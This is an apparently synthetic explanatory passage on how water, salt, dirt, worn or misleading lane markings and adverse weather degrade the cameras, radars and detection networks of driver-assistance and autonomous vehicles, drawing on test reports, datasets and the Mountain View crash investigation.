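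*A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) used a camera, lidars and a radar to record the spray behind a vehicle. At close range, water hit the windscreen continuously, and an active cleaning system could not keep the camera's view clear. Droplets did not build up on one lidar because the whole unit spins and flings them off, but spray in the air still produced false points behind the leading vehicle. The radar detected that vehicle throughout.

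However, water on a radar's cover can still affect it. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) reports one engineer's account that water smeared across a bumper at speed affects the radar behind it more than droplets on a stationary bumper do. A static spray test could therefore overstate how well the radar works on a wet motorway.

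### Ice and condensation

Snow can block a camera that is slightly warmer than the air around it. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, describes how flakes melt into slush on the lens or its window, then refreeze into an opaque layer. Salt in the slush delays refreezing by lowering its freezing point, but the salt stays behind when the water evaporates.

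Condensation forms when glass is colder than the dew point, the temperature at which the air next to it can no longer hold all its water vapour. AXA gives the example of a car leaving a warm parking garage on a cold day. The windscreen cools quickly, and moisture from the cabin air settles as tiny droplets on the inside, where the wipers can't reach. Warm, dry air from the ventilation usually clears them within minutes, but the car may already be on the road by then.

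### What soiling datasets contain

Research on dirty car cameras grew largely out of work at Valeo, a French parts supplier. *SoilingNet* (2019) used a network to recognise soiling so that the car could wash the lens or rely less on its image. *WoodScape* (2019) introduced a driving dataset from four fisheye cameras, including the first public images taken through soiled lenses. Valeo published only 5,000 of the 76,448 images in the full soiling collection.

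In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) re-examined the public images. The labels mark each area as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. About 39% of the pixels are clear, 30% are opaque, and the rest are transparent or semi-transparent. These lenses are unusually dirty, so the percentages don't show how dirty cameras are on ordinary roads.

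The dataset also had faults that make earlier results look too good. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the original split put frames from the same run in both the training and test sets, so a network could score well by memorizing a particular splash of mud. Beránek and colleagues also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous labels, and about 1,375 with inconsistent labels for the partly transparent classes. Together these make up more than half of the public images.

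Beránek and colleagues trained nine networks to label every pixel, keeping each run of frames entirely in either the training set or the test set. The best network reached 94.0% accuracy, against 87.4% for an earlier Valeo network that labelled blocks of four by four pixels. The two scores are only loosely comparable because Valeo trained and tested its network on the full private collection. They also measure only how well software finds dirt, not whether the camera is still safe to use. A camera with a tenth of its view covered may be safe if the dirt hides the sky, but not if it hides a crossing pedestrian.

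*Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on driving tasks instead. It added artificial dirt, water blur, scratches and soiling patterns from WoodScape to the camera images in nuScenes, a widely used set of city driving recordings. The dirt and water effects come in three strengths. Because the labels stay the same, researchers can compare a network's output on the clean and soiled versions of the same image.

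| Task | Network | Clean score | Score with soiling | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the area that vehicles occupy | SimpleBEV | 47.4 | 34.3 | 27.6% |
| Marking road layout | BEVCar | 70.9 | 60.1 | 15.2% |
| Detecting objects in three dimensions | BEVFusion | 56.6 | 48.6 | 14.1% |

Each row uses a different task and measure, so the table doesn't show which network is most robust to soiling. But every network lost a substantial part of its performance under moderate artificial soiling.

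Kumar and colleagues also compared clean and soiled images using a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The strongest dirt lowered the index by 0.88 and the strongest water blur by 0.45, because dirt covers pixels completely while blur leaves the broad outline of the scene. The soiling patterns from WoodScape, which imitate a thin haze, lowered it by only 0.07. A salt film would probably resemble this haze in shade, but it could be far worse in low sun. The overlays are generated from only the recorded image and a mask, so they can't reproduce the light that a film scatters into the picture from a sun outside the frame. Kumar and colleagues caution that synthetic soiling only approximates real soiling.

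### The shortage of measurements with salt

Salt is largely missing from this research. *SoildNet* (2019), another early study of soiled cameras, lists snow, raindrops, fog, mud, grass, oil, dust and sand. The 2022 thesis on surround-view cameras lists mud, dirt, water and detergent foam. Stowe and colleagues give water, snow, ice, dirt, mud and insects as examples of films on a sensor. Some of the winter images may show salt labeled as dirt, but no one can separate its effect from that of the mud.

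Published measurements of driving cameras behind a known amount of dried salt seem to be rare or nonexistent. Radar research has the same gap. In Evertiq's *Sensor placement key as dust and water threaten radar accuracy* (2025), Kang, a researcher who had tested radar with dust and water, says that future work should include salt and snow. He also notes that moist dust stays on a sensor longer than water alone. Manufacturers do expose sensors to salt in test chambers, according to one of the engineers Stowe and colleagues interviewed. However, these chambers normally test for corrosion, so a camera can pass even if the salt crust on its lens blocks its view.

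The missing experiment is simple in principle: a laboratory could spray glass with measured amounts of brine, dry it, and record the same scene with a lamp at different angles. But it is difficult to soil the glass consistently. *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus* (2026) describes a machine that deposits dust on car cameras automatically, because people who apply it by hand get inconsistent results. Scheiber (2024), in *Verschmutzungseinfluss auf kamerabasierte Fahrfunktionen*, a German thesis on dirt and camera-based driving functions, found no standardised method for testing such functions with contaminated sensors.

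### Tests on whole cars

The best-known tests of complete cars are reported in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), by the American motoring organisation AAA. It tested four 2020 crossovers on a closed course in California. A nozzle sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at a middle setting. The road stayed dry and no water reached the radars, so the test isolated the effect of water on the glass in front of the camera.

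With lane-keeping assistance on at 45 mph (72 km/h), the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 wet runs. The Volkswagen Tiguan left the lane in all four of its runs and the Toyota RAV4 in two. The RAV4 also left the lane in one of four dry runs, so water doesn't account for every failure. AAA's summary doesn't include a total for the dry runs.

To test automatic emergency braking, AAA drove at a stationary dummy car. It left out the Tiguan, whose braking relied on radar alone. It then repeated both tests with a dirty windscreen, using a six-inch-square stamp to print a pattern of dirt and insect spots in front of the camera.

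| Car | Speed | Collisions, clean and dry | Collisions, simulated rain | Collisions, dirty windscreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Buick Enclave | 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
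| Toyota RAV4 | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

AAA reported collisions in 17% of wet runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h). The 17% corresponds to two collisions in twelve planned runs, although AAA stopped testing the RAV4 at that speed after it hit the dummy twice. Results also differed widely between cars. The RAV4 had five of the six wet collisions, one of them at 22 mph, while the Santa Fe stopped every time and the Buick did slightly better in the wet than in the dry. With at most four runs per car in each condition, the results show that water on the glass can defeat a production system, but not how often.

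In AAA's tests, the dirty windscreen caused no collisions and made little difference to lane keeping, which is consistent with small opaque spots mostly dimming the image. The result is weaker evidence about salt, because AAA never tested in low sun, when a light-scattering film does the most harm. AAA also acknowledged that denser dirt might change the results. According to CarPro's *AAA Heavy Rain Affects Vehicle Safety Systems*, none of the test conditions triggered an alert, so drivers whose cars drifted out of lane got no warning from the system.

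Stowe and colleagues at Virginia Tech ran newer and broader tests for NHTSA. They recorded a moving target car with two cameras, five radars and four lidars, and degraded the sensors at three levels of severity. For the cameras and lidars they used acrylic samples, including some sandblasted to imitate pitting and scratches and others with blobs of silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. Sandblasting weakened the response of both types of sensor. The sealant did less harm and sometimes strengthened the returning signal, apparently because it acted as a lens. Road grime and poor repairs significantly reduced sensor range and the number of points the sensors returned.

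On complete cars, the effects ranged from none to a feature shutting down. Several manufacturers told the researchers that they disable a feature if a check finds its sensors degraded, reasoning that the driver is responsible anyway. That policy would not be enough for a driverless car. The project concentrated on damage and deposits that build up over years or are hard to remove, so a salt film that one wash removes fell outside its main scope.

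Consumer rating programmes have started to test driver assistance in less than ideal conditions. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, defined "robustness layers" for its 2026 crash-avoidance tests. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* examines two environmental conditions, night and clutter, but not dirty sensors.

### Cleaning the camera

Salt dissolves readily in water, so a washer removes it more easily than tree sap or tar. The cleaning system in *SoildNet* sprays warm water on the lens when software detects soiling. A short squirt may dissolve the crust without carrying the salt away, and the brine then dries into a thinner film. Many systems therefore follow the washer with a jet of air or a wiper. In winter the fluid also needs antifreeze to keep it from freezing on the lens.

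Wipers remove water and loosened dirt from the windscreen, but they can smear a dry salt film and drag grit across the glass. Few exposed cameras have wipers. Heaters melt ice and clear condensation, and some manufacturers also put them in bumpers to keep the forward radar clear. Heaters do not remove salt, and they can turn a transparent layer of brine into a white crust by evaporating the water, so they work best with a washer.

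A hydrophobic lens coating makes water form beads that roll off easily, while a hydrophilic one spreads it into an even sheet that distorts the view less. Neither removes salt, and a bead that doesn't roll off dries into a spot. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes the protection from coated lenses as partial and notes that water-repellent sprays need frequent reapplication. An ultrasonic cleaner, which vibrates the lens to shake off droplets, costs over €100 per camera and needs its own power supply and electronics.

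Their alternative blows air across the lens. A blower on the car feeds a half-inch tube that branches to the cameras, and a flat nozzle beside each lens creates a curtain of air that breaks up and disperses droplets. The parts cost less than €100 in total. Sabry and colleagues tested the system on one camera in December rain, using a small detection network to look for a pedestrian. They recorded each condition for 100 seconds:

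| Condition | Share of frames with the pedestrian detected |
|---|---|
| No rain | 100% |
| Rain, no air | 8.3% |
| Rain with air | 41.6% |

Detection improved fivefold, but the network still missed the pedestrian in more than half the frames. The evidence is also weak because the test used only one short recording per condition, and the rain could have changed between them. The test didn't involve salt either. Air should help if it removes salty droplets before they dry, but it probably won't remove a crust, and it could dry any brine it doesn't blow away.

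Carmakers are beginning to treat winter grime as a problem for automated driving. Futurism reported on a salt-covered Cybercab prototype in Chicago. The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which relies on cameras. Photographs showed liquid running down the rear bumper from what appeared to be a rear-camera washer. Many other manufacturers already fit one, but Tesla's existing models lacked it at the time of the report, and owners in snowy regions had been asking for it. The photographs don't show how well the washer removes dried salt or how long its fluid lasts. *SoildNet* notes that a camera washer with its own tank needs refilling. A robotaxi has no driver to notice an empty tank, so the car has to monitor the level itself and return to its depot before the fluid runs out.

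## Worn, covered and misleading lane markings

Even with a clean camera in clear air, a car can lose track of the lane when the markings are worn, covered or misleading. Lane keeping also tolerates smaller errors than most other perception tasks. A car can brake safely for a lorry even if its estimate of the lorry's position is off by a metre, but the same error in the position of a lane line can put the car in the next lane.

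### How a camera finds a lane

How well a lane line shows up depends on the road surface as well as the paint. Suppose white paint reflects 50% of the daylight, asphalt 10% and pale concrete 30%. By the formula used earlier for glare, the contrast between line and road is (50 − 10)/(50 + 10), or 0.67, on asphalt and 0.25 on concrete. If traffic wears away three-quarters of the paint evenly, the line's average reflectance drops to 20% on asphalt and 35% on concrete. The contrast is then 0.33 on asphalt but only 0.08 on concrete, so the same wear can leave a line usable on asphalt but almost invisible on concrete.

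Older lane software searched for pairs of edges about a stripe's width apart, whereas newer systems use a trained network to mark the points that belong to a line. Both then fit a curve through the points, often of this form:

y = c₀ + c₁x + ½c₂x²

Here y is the sideways distance from the car to the line at a distance x ahead. The coefficient c₀ is the value of y at the car (x = 0), c₁ is the line's direction relative to the car, and c₂ is its curvature. The curve fills the gaps between dashes. Tracking software then compares it with the curve from the previous frame, since a real lane doesn't jump sideways in a thirtieth of a second.

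Kerbs, barriers, the edge of the asphalt, a stored map and other traffic can all help when the paint is poor. According to Tesla's manual, as reported in SlashGear's *This Tesla Autopilot Limitation Has Drivers Worried*, the car may line itself up with the vehicle ahead when it can't determine the markings accurately. This works only while the vehicle ahead stays in the lane.

A small error in the curve quickly becomes a steering error. If the fitted line points one degree too far to the left, it is about 0.5 m out of place 30 m ahead. A simple steering controller aims for a point in the middle of the lane at a set distance ahead and drives an arc towards it. The curvature of that arc is

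κ = 2e / L²

where e is the sideways distance to the target point and L is the distance ahead. An error of 0.5 m at 30 m gives an arc with a radius of 900 m, which looks almost straight. At 108 km/h, however, it accelerates the car sideways at 1 metre per second squared. A car 1.95 m wide in a 12-foot (3.66 m) lane has about 0.85 m to spare on each side. If the false line keeps veering away and the error persists, the car crosses the real line after 1.3 seconds.

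### Markings too faint to see

Fading has little effect on lane detection until it passes a certain point, after which accuracy drops sharply. ASCE's *Engineers algorithm helps automated vehicles overcome poor road lane markings* (2024) describes trials with an instrumented car on live motorways and on a controlled stretch where researchers altered the markings. The car's own lane departure warning was accurate more than 95% of the time when the lines had faded by 50%, but only 54% of the time when they had faded by 75%. The exact threshold is specific to that car's system. Still, when lines have faded by half, a road agency may not be able to tell from such a system's performance how soon it will stop working.

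Owners' accounts fit this pattern but are weak evidence. In *Tesla autopilot confused on mountain freeway*, a driver posting as Sacramento describes a new Model Y that drifted on Interstate 80 when the edge line disappeared. The trouble began above the snow line, where the markings became inconsistent.

Losing one line matters much less if the other is in good condition. Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, tested this for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) in the summer of 2020. They drove two production cars at 45 mph (72 km/h) along a test lane whose left line was missing for just over 100 feet, or about a second and a half. The cars stayed centred in 57 of 58 runs by following the solid line on the right. In the other run, on a wet road at night, one car's steering assistance switched off with an alert and the car moved left. The researchers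 calculated that it would have left the road in less than a second if the test driver hadn't taken over.

### The Mountain View crash

A worn line is more dangerous when a clearer one runs close beside it. Two such lines ran side by side in Mountain View, California, where a 2017 Tesla Model X left its lane on 23 March 2018 and crashed, killing its driver. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States.

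The Tesla was heading south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. The leftmost lane split off ahead as an exit. A gore, a triangle of asphalt that traffic is not supposed to enter, separated the two lanes and had a solid white line along each side. It was 630 feet (192 m) long and widened to 17.5 feet (5.3 m). A crash attenuator, which crumples to slow a car before it hits the concrete barrier behind, stood at the wide end.

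Given these dimensions, the two lines separated at an angle of only about 1.6°. The right-hand line, which marked the true left edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded along the first half of the gore. The left-hand line, which bordered the exit lane, was easier to see. About six seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the gore without warning. Two seconds later the car was midway between the white lines and no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the cruise control began to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph. The driver neither braked nor steered, and the car hit the attenuator at 71 mph (114 km/h).

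Tesla's engineers suspected that Autopilot had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had identified a stronger line on the left, or both. The worn paint was therefore probably part of the explanation, but NTSB never established exactly why the car steered left. It attributed the error to the limitations of Autopilot's vision software. The sun was also shining towards the camera, from 6° left of centre and 26° above the horizon. Investigators who drove the route four days later at the same time of morning saw minor glare and could easily see the lines. However, what they saw doesn't show what the camera recorded, and the investigation did not determine what effect the sunlight had.

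The crash also involved several failures unrelated to lane paint. The official probable cause includes the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone. Autopilot's ineffective check on his attention contributed. The collision warning and automatic braking did not respond because Tesla had not designed them to detect an attenuator. Another car had wrecked the attenuator eleven days earlier, and California's road agency, Caltrans, had not replaced it. NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

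The car's stored data suggest that the error was repeatable. On 27 February and 19 March, Autopilot steered left, apparently in the same place, and the driver corrected it within two seconds. The Truth About Cars' *Hold the Line* (2018) describes a video of the same error in another Tesla, which followed the left line towards the barrier when its driver returned to the site. This was a single uncontrolled run. The site may have confused human drivers too, since vehicles had hit the attenuator at least five times in the three years before the crash.

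### Snow and water over the paint

Snow can hide every lane line and create new edges. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles on Operation and Maintenance of Minnesota Roads* (2023) shows a road after heavy snowfall with clear wheel tracks but buried lane lines. A camera image of such a road contains two pairs of strong edges, none of which marks a lane.

In early 2021, Boyapati and colleagues tested two cars on natural snow and ice on a closed track: a production Level 2 car that found lanes with cameras, and a Level 3 prototype that followed a programmed path by matching its lidar readings to a detailed map. Each car made seven runs in each condition. A run failed if the automated steering cut out or would not switch on, or if the car strayed more than 2.8 feet (0.85 m) from the centre of its intended path.

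| Task and road condition | Successful runs, camera car | Successful runs, lidar-and-map car |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, clear and dry | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Lane keeping, snow with tyre ruts | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Lane keeping, ploughed lane with lines still covered | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Lane keeping, ice | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Lane change between ruts | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Lane change from clear road onto ruts | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

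The camera car stayed in the ploughed lane even though snow still covered the markings. The plough had cut a dark strip with white edges, which the software probably treated as lane lines. This worked because the plough had followed the lane. On the icy road, the car wandered right and then left where the ploughing pattern changed, though it stayed within the limit. FHWA's fact sheet on the tests, *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, includes a picture of the car following piled-up snow into the next lane.

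The camera car failed in two ways on rutted roads. If snow already covered the lines at the start, the steering assistance would not switch on, which is inconvenient but safe. If the car began on a clear road and moved onto a rutted one, the assistance was already steering, and the car left its intended path in all seven runs. This second failure is more dangerous, and a driver could encounter it after switching the system on in a cleared town centre and driving into the hills.

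The prototype's failures came from losing its position on the map. In one run it was about 5 feet off its path, but its software calculated that it was more than 80 feet off. The prototype also had the map and a programmed route, and it entered the ruts at only 15 mph, so its better record doesn't isolate the effect of using lidar instead of cameras. The tests show that a car can hold a lane without seeing any paint if it has another way to locate the lane.

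Goberville, Kadav and Asher (2022) of Western Michigan University report in *Tire Track Identification* that a leading supplier's camera system detected both lane lines in only 21.8% of the driving in Kalamazoo during the winter of 2020–21. Its confidence was high enough for safety features in less than 1% of all frames. These figures come from one supplier and one winter, and they include roads where no camera could have found the paint.

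The same team tried to use tyre tracks instead, as human drivers do. They drove a Kia Niro with a forward camera, selected 1,500 images with visible tracks and outlined the tracks by hand. They trained several simple models on 1,200 of the images to decide whether each pixel belonged to a track, and tested them on the other 300. They scored the models by intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the hand-drawn outline overlap, divided by the total area that either one covers. The most practical model scored 83.2%, averaged over track and background, and could process more than 1,000 frames a second.

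The paper's abstract presents this as confident detection in 83% of frames, against under 1% for the commercial system. The results section supports only the overlap score, which measures how well the outlines match, not how many frames the model got right. The commercial system was also used in ordinary winter driving, whereas Goberville and colleagues chose images with visible tracks and gave their models a fixed region to treat as road. Adding each pixel's position raised the score of the same type of model from 75.7% to 83.2%, so part of its success may come from learning where tracks usually appear in the picture. Detecting tyre tracks is still useful, but they show where earlier drivers went, and on a snowy three-lane road they may form two lanes or lead to an exit.

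Water is less of an obstacle than snow. In the 2020 summer tests, a wet road had no consistent effect, and one car did better in the wet in one test. Boyapati and colleagues set up a lane that ended, with a solid line guiding traffic to the right. On a dry day, the car crossed that line by more than 5 feet in all ten runs. On a wet road at night, under lamps that produced glare, it changed lanes correctly in all nine. The researchers offer no explanation, but a single test on a dry road would have been a poor guide to how the car behaved in the wet. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), an earlier study of five vehicles, found a clearer pattern when water or ice affected the sensors as well as the road. Rain and ice still caused problems for the cars that combined radar with cameras, but less consistently than for the car that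 relied on cameras alone.

### Brine lines and other false markings

Road crews spray brine before a storm to stop ice from bonding to the road. Arizona's transport department, ADOT, distinguishes this proactive measure from the de-icing products it applies once snow has stuck. When snow falls on the dried salt, the lowest layer stays wet enough for a plough to scrape the rest away.

The lorry usually sprays through a row of nozzles that point straight down, leaving bare road between the narrow streams so that tyres keep some grip before the storm arrives. Each stream dries into a separate stripe.

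Brine lines therefore share most of the features that lane software looks for. They are pale, continuous and parallel to the lane, and in the image they converge towards the horizon as painted lines do. A person can tell them from paint because they are thinner and come in closely spaced groups. A network can learn this difference only if its training images include brine lines. The two should be easier to tell apart at night, because glass beads in road paint send headlamp light back towards the car, and salt contains no beads. Traffic also spreads the dried salt across the road and makes the asphalt paler, which lowers the contrast of the real markings by day.

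It is much less clear how often brine lines mislead a car. The federal project behind FHWA's *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (2019) tested five production cars in winter conditions on a track. ITS International's *AVs and poor weather bad mix* lists salt brine among those conditions, along with snow-covered lines, blowing snow and sun glare. But measured error rates for dried brine stripes are hard to find, as are investigated crashes with brine lines as an established cause. The hazard is a reasonable inference from how lane detection works and how cars behave around other false lines. SlashGear recalls a 2019 experiment in which researchers used stickers on the road to steer a Tesla towards dangerous traffic, though those researchers meant to mislead the car and brine crews do not.

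There is stronger evidence that old paint can mislead these systems. In a video from March 2017, a Tesla on Autopilot follows a lane stripe straight into a barrier. Fortune (2017) reports that road workers had shifted the lanes, barely obscured the original stripe and marked the new route with much less obvious reflective markers. The magazine judged misleading markings the likely cause, but it relied on the video, not the car's data. Grinding off old paint doesn't always solve the problem, because it can leave a smooth or pale scar in the shape of the line.

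Clear lane markings can also mislead when they no longer apply. Boyapati and colleagues placed barrels across a test lane so that cars had to cross a solid line, as at roadworks. One of the two production cars followed the painted lane towards the barrels in all 37 runs, regardless of weather. The other detected the barrels every time but got through in only 22 of 39 runs, and in none of the nine on a wet road at night. Driverless taxis have also entered construction zones, with no test driver to take over.

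Tar seams are dark but smooth, so they can shine like paint when the sun is low or the road is wet. They follow cracks and joints, some of which run along the lane for long distances. Some Tesla owners report online that their cars swerve at tar lines, but nobody has checked these anecdotes against the cars' records. A guard rail's shadow has an edge as straight as a painted line. According to SlashGear, Tesla's manual lists shadows on lane markings and other visible markings among the conditions in which steering assistance is especially unlikely to work as intended.

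Cars do reject some false lines. In another of the 2020 tests, imitation brake marks veered from one lane into the next, and both cars kept to their lane in all 55 runs. On the wet road at night, one car moved sideways by less than a foot each time it passed the marks. However, the real markings in this test were in good condition, and a car on a salted road with worn paint may not have such a clear alternative to the false line.

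### What cameras need from the paint

Width, contrast and reflectivity each affect how much of a line the camera can detect. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the width of a line in the image is

width in pixels = 1,000 × line width / distance

At 50 m, a 4-inch (10 cm) line is 2 pixels wide and a 6-inch (15 cm) line is 3. The extra pixel can matter when wear has broken up the edges. Dash length also matters, because the camera views the road at a shallow angle. For a camera 1.3 m above the ground, a 10-foot dash 50 m ahead covers less than two rows of pixels.

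At night, a line's brightness depends on its retroreflectivity, which is how well its glass beads return headlamp light towards the car. Engineers measure this as the light returned per unit of light received, in millicandelas per square metre per lux. Since 2022, US federal rules have required agencies to adopt a method for keeping lane lines at 50 or more on most busy roads with limits of 35 mph and above, and they recommend 100 where the limit is 70 mph or more. Those values are meant for dry roads and human drivers. When water covers the beads at night, a line that passes the dry measurement can nearly disappear. By day the beads matter little, and a line that passes can still have too little contrast with pale concrete.

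Less is known about what cameras need. MnDOT's *Pavement Markings to Support Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that earlier studies had largely neglected the width of broken lines, the pattern of dashes and gaps, and contrast markings, which set white paint against a black border. The department therefore sponsored trials on roads in Minnesota and Texas, by day and by night, and on a closed course at Texas A&M University. The researchers varied the width and quality of the markings and the ratio of dash to gap, and recorded how camera-based systems responded. MnDOT's earlier *Drive MN Final Report* (2023) concluded that parts of the state's road network do not suit some driver-assistance features.

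Agencies are also changing how they inspect their roads. Florida's transport department evaluated a vehicle-mounted device that measures markings across the full width of a lane in one pass. It records their contrast, colour, type and width as well as their retroreflectivity. An agency could use these data to find lines that are bright enough for headlamps but too faint for a camera in daylight, and repaint those first. The current federal manual on road markings includes a part on automated vehicles, which favours lines at least 6 inches wide on motorways.

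Wider paint would not have helped much at Mountain View, where both lines were already 8 inches wide. Caltrans repainted them after the crash and, in July 2018, filled the gore with chevrons so that it no longer looked like an empty lane. The NTSB found that the lack of chevrons probably did not contribute to the crash. Tesla had told investigators that the software in that car would have steered the same way even with chevrons, although newer versions might use them to tell a gore from a lane.

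## How trained networks fail on degraded images

A driver approaching a grey van from behind in mist usually recognises it before the details are clear. A detection network may give the same van a score too low to count as a detection, even though the van's outline is still in the image. This failure depends partly on the network's training images and partly on how the network turns pixels into a score.

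### Why a network misses what a person can see

Training reduces a network's total error over all the training images. If one image in a thousand shows a snowy road, snow accounts for only a small part of that error, and a small improvement on dry roads can outweigh a large loss in snow. Some objects are rare too. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video. Those images contain 139,549 labelled cars but only 2,732 buses, none of them in snow.

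The first layers of a typical network find edges by comparing neighbouring pixels, so low contrast weakens their response. In a simplified example, a filter responds to the edge of a van with a value of 1.0 in clear air. The network subtracts a learned threshold of 0.3, replaces any negative result with zero and outputs 0.7. Fog that leaves 22% of the contrast reduces the response to 0.22, below the threshold, so the network outputs zero. A real network has thousands of filters, and some will still respond, but training on clear images set their thresholds. Human vision adapts to the contrast of the scene, and a driver can also use several seconds of movement.

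Networks also rely on texture more than people do. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. When shown a cat with an elephant's skin, people mostly answered "cat" and standard networks often answered "elephant". Rain, blur and compression destroy fine texture before they destroy outlines, so they remove the information these networks depend on most.

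The confidence score doesn't reliably fall when this happens. Many classifiers calculate it from raw scores for each class. With two classes whose raw scores are a and b, the confidence in the first is

confidence = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the raw scores a and b are 6 and 2, the confidence is 98%. If fog halves both scores, to 3 and 1, the confidence is still 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between the two classes' scores and has no term for how unusual the image is. An unfamiliar pattern, such as a smear of salt, can therefore produce a high score by accident.

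### How researchers measure the loss

Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If an image contains ten cars and the network returns eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 6/8 (75%) and recall is 6/10 (60%). Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

Average precision is a detector's precision averaged over the whole range of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages that figure over all object classes, and a perfect score is 1. In the common version called mAP50, a box counts as correct if it has the right class and the area it shares with the hand-drawn box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover, a ratio called intersection over union.

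To measure robustness, researchers usually divide the score on degraded images by the score on clean ones:

robustness ratio = average score on degraded images / score on clean images

YOLO11m, one of the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, scored 0.6818 in clear weather, 0.6878 in fog, 0.5174 in rain, 0.5157 in snow and 0.3165 at night. The last four scores average 0.5094, and the ratio of that average to the clear-weather score is about 0.75. For night alone the ratio is 0.46, so the average makes the detector look much safer at night than it is.

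A detector with a high ratio can still perform worse in bad conditions than one with a lower ratio. Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, had the highest ratio in the same study at 0.80, but its average score in bad conditions was only 0.45. YOLO11m lost a larger share of its performance but still scored higher in those conditions because it started from a higher score.

This way of testing goes back to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths to photographs used for image classification. ACDC (2021) instead collected real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with matching views of the same places in normal conditions. In 2023, nuScenes-C added artificial damage to the camera and lidar recordings in nuScenes. RoboBEV, from the same year, tested networks that combine images from several cameras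 into a view from above, and its tests included broken cameras and missing frames.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people. Each trained for 100 passes through 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. The team then tested the detectors, without any adjustment, on ACDC images of real fog, rain, snow and night.

| Detector | Clear-weather mAP50 | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Robustness ratio |
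|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.80 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.69 |

Every detector lost at least half its score at night. DETR, which uses a newer transformer design, did worst. But its score was so low even in clear weather that the shared training recipe probably didn't suit it, so its result is poor evidence about transformers in general.

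It is more surprising that the detectors showed no loss in fog, but the comparison may explain it. The clear-weather scores come from BDD100K and the bad-weather scores from ACDC, so the camera, the country and the traffic changed along with the weather. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each and the foggy ones about 4. A less crowded scene is usually easier, which could hide the harm done by fog. Three of the detectors scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, and Mahin and colleagues recorded these gains as a loss of 0%. Their design doesn't isolate the effect of the environment, although they say it does. Testing on ACDC's matching views in normal conditions would have come closer to isolating it.

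Losses also varied widely between classes. In rain, YOLO11m lost 6% of its score for cars and 52% for buses. At night it lost 22% for cars, 35% for people, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. The bus and truck figures for night are rough because the images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Mahin and colleagues attribute the stable scores for cars to their large, distinctive shape, but buses are larger, so size can't be the whole explanation. Buses were also the rarest class in training, and the European buses in ACDC may look different from American ones.

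The study also measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a detector returns 100 boxes with scores of about 0.9 and only 60 are correct, its confidence is 0.3 too high. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all score ranges, weighted by the number of boxes in each. DETR's calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in every condition, so bad weather doesn't make every network overconfident.

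However, calibration covers only the objects that a detector reports, because a missed object has no confidence score. YOLO11m's detections of people were about as likely to be correct at night as by day (74% precision versus 75%), but its recall fell from 55% to 36%, so at night it missed nearly two-thirds of the people.

### Simulated damage and real weather

Fog barely affected those detectors, but Vassilev and colleagues found it to be one of the two most harmful conditions in their tests, along with a low sun. They used the driving simulator CARLA, where they could place the same stop sign at the same distance and change only the conditions. They tested YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two sizes of DETR and a faster variant called RT-DETR, all trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. Performance fell further as the sign got more distant, and also when the sign was partly hidden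 in bad weather.

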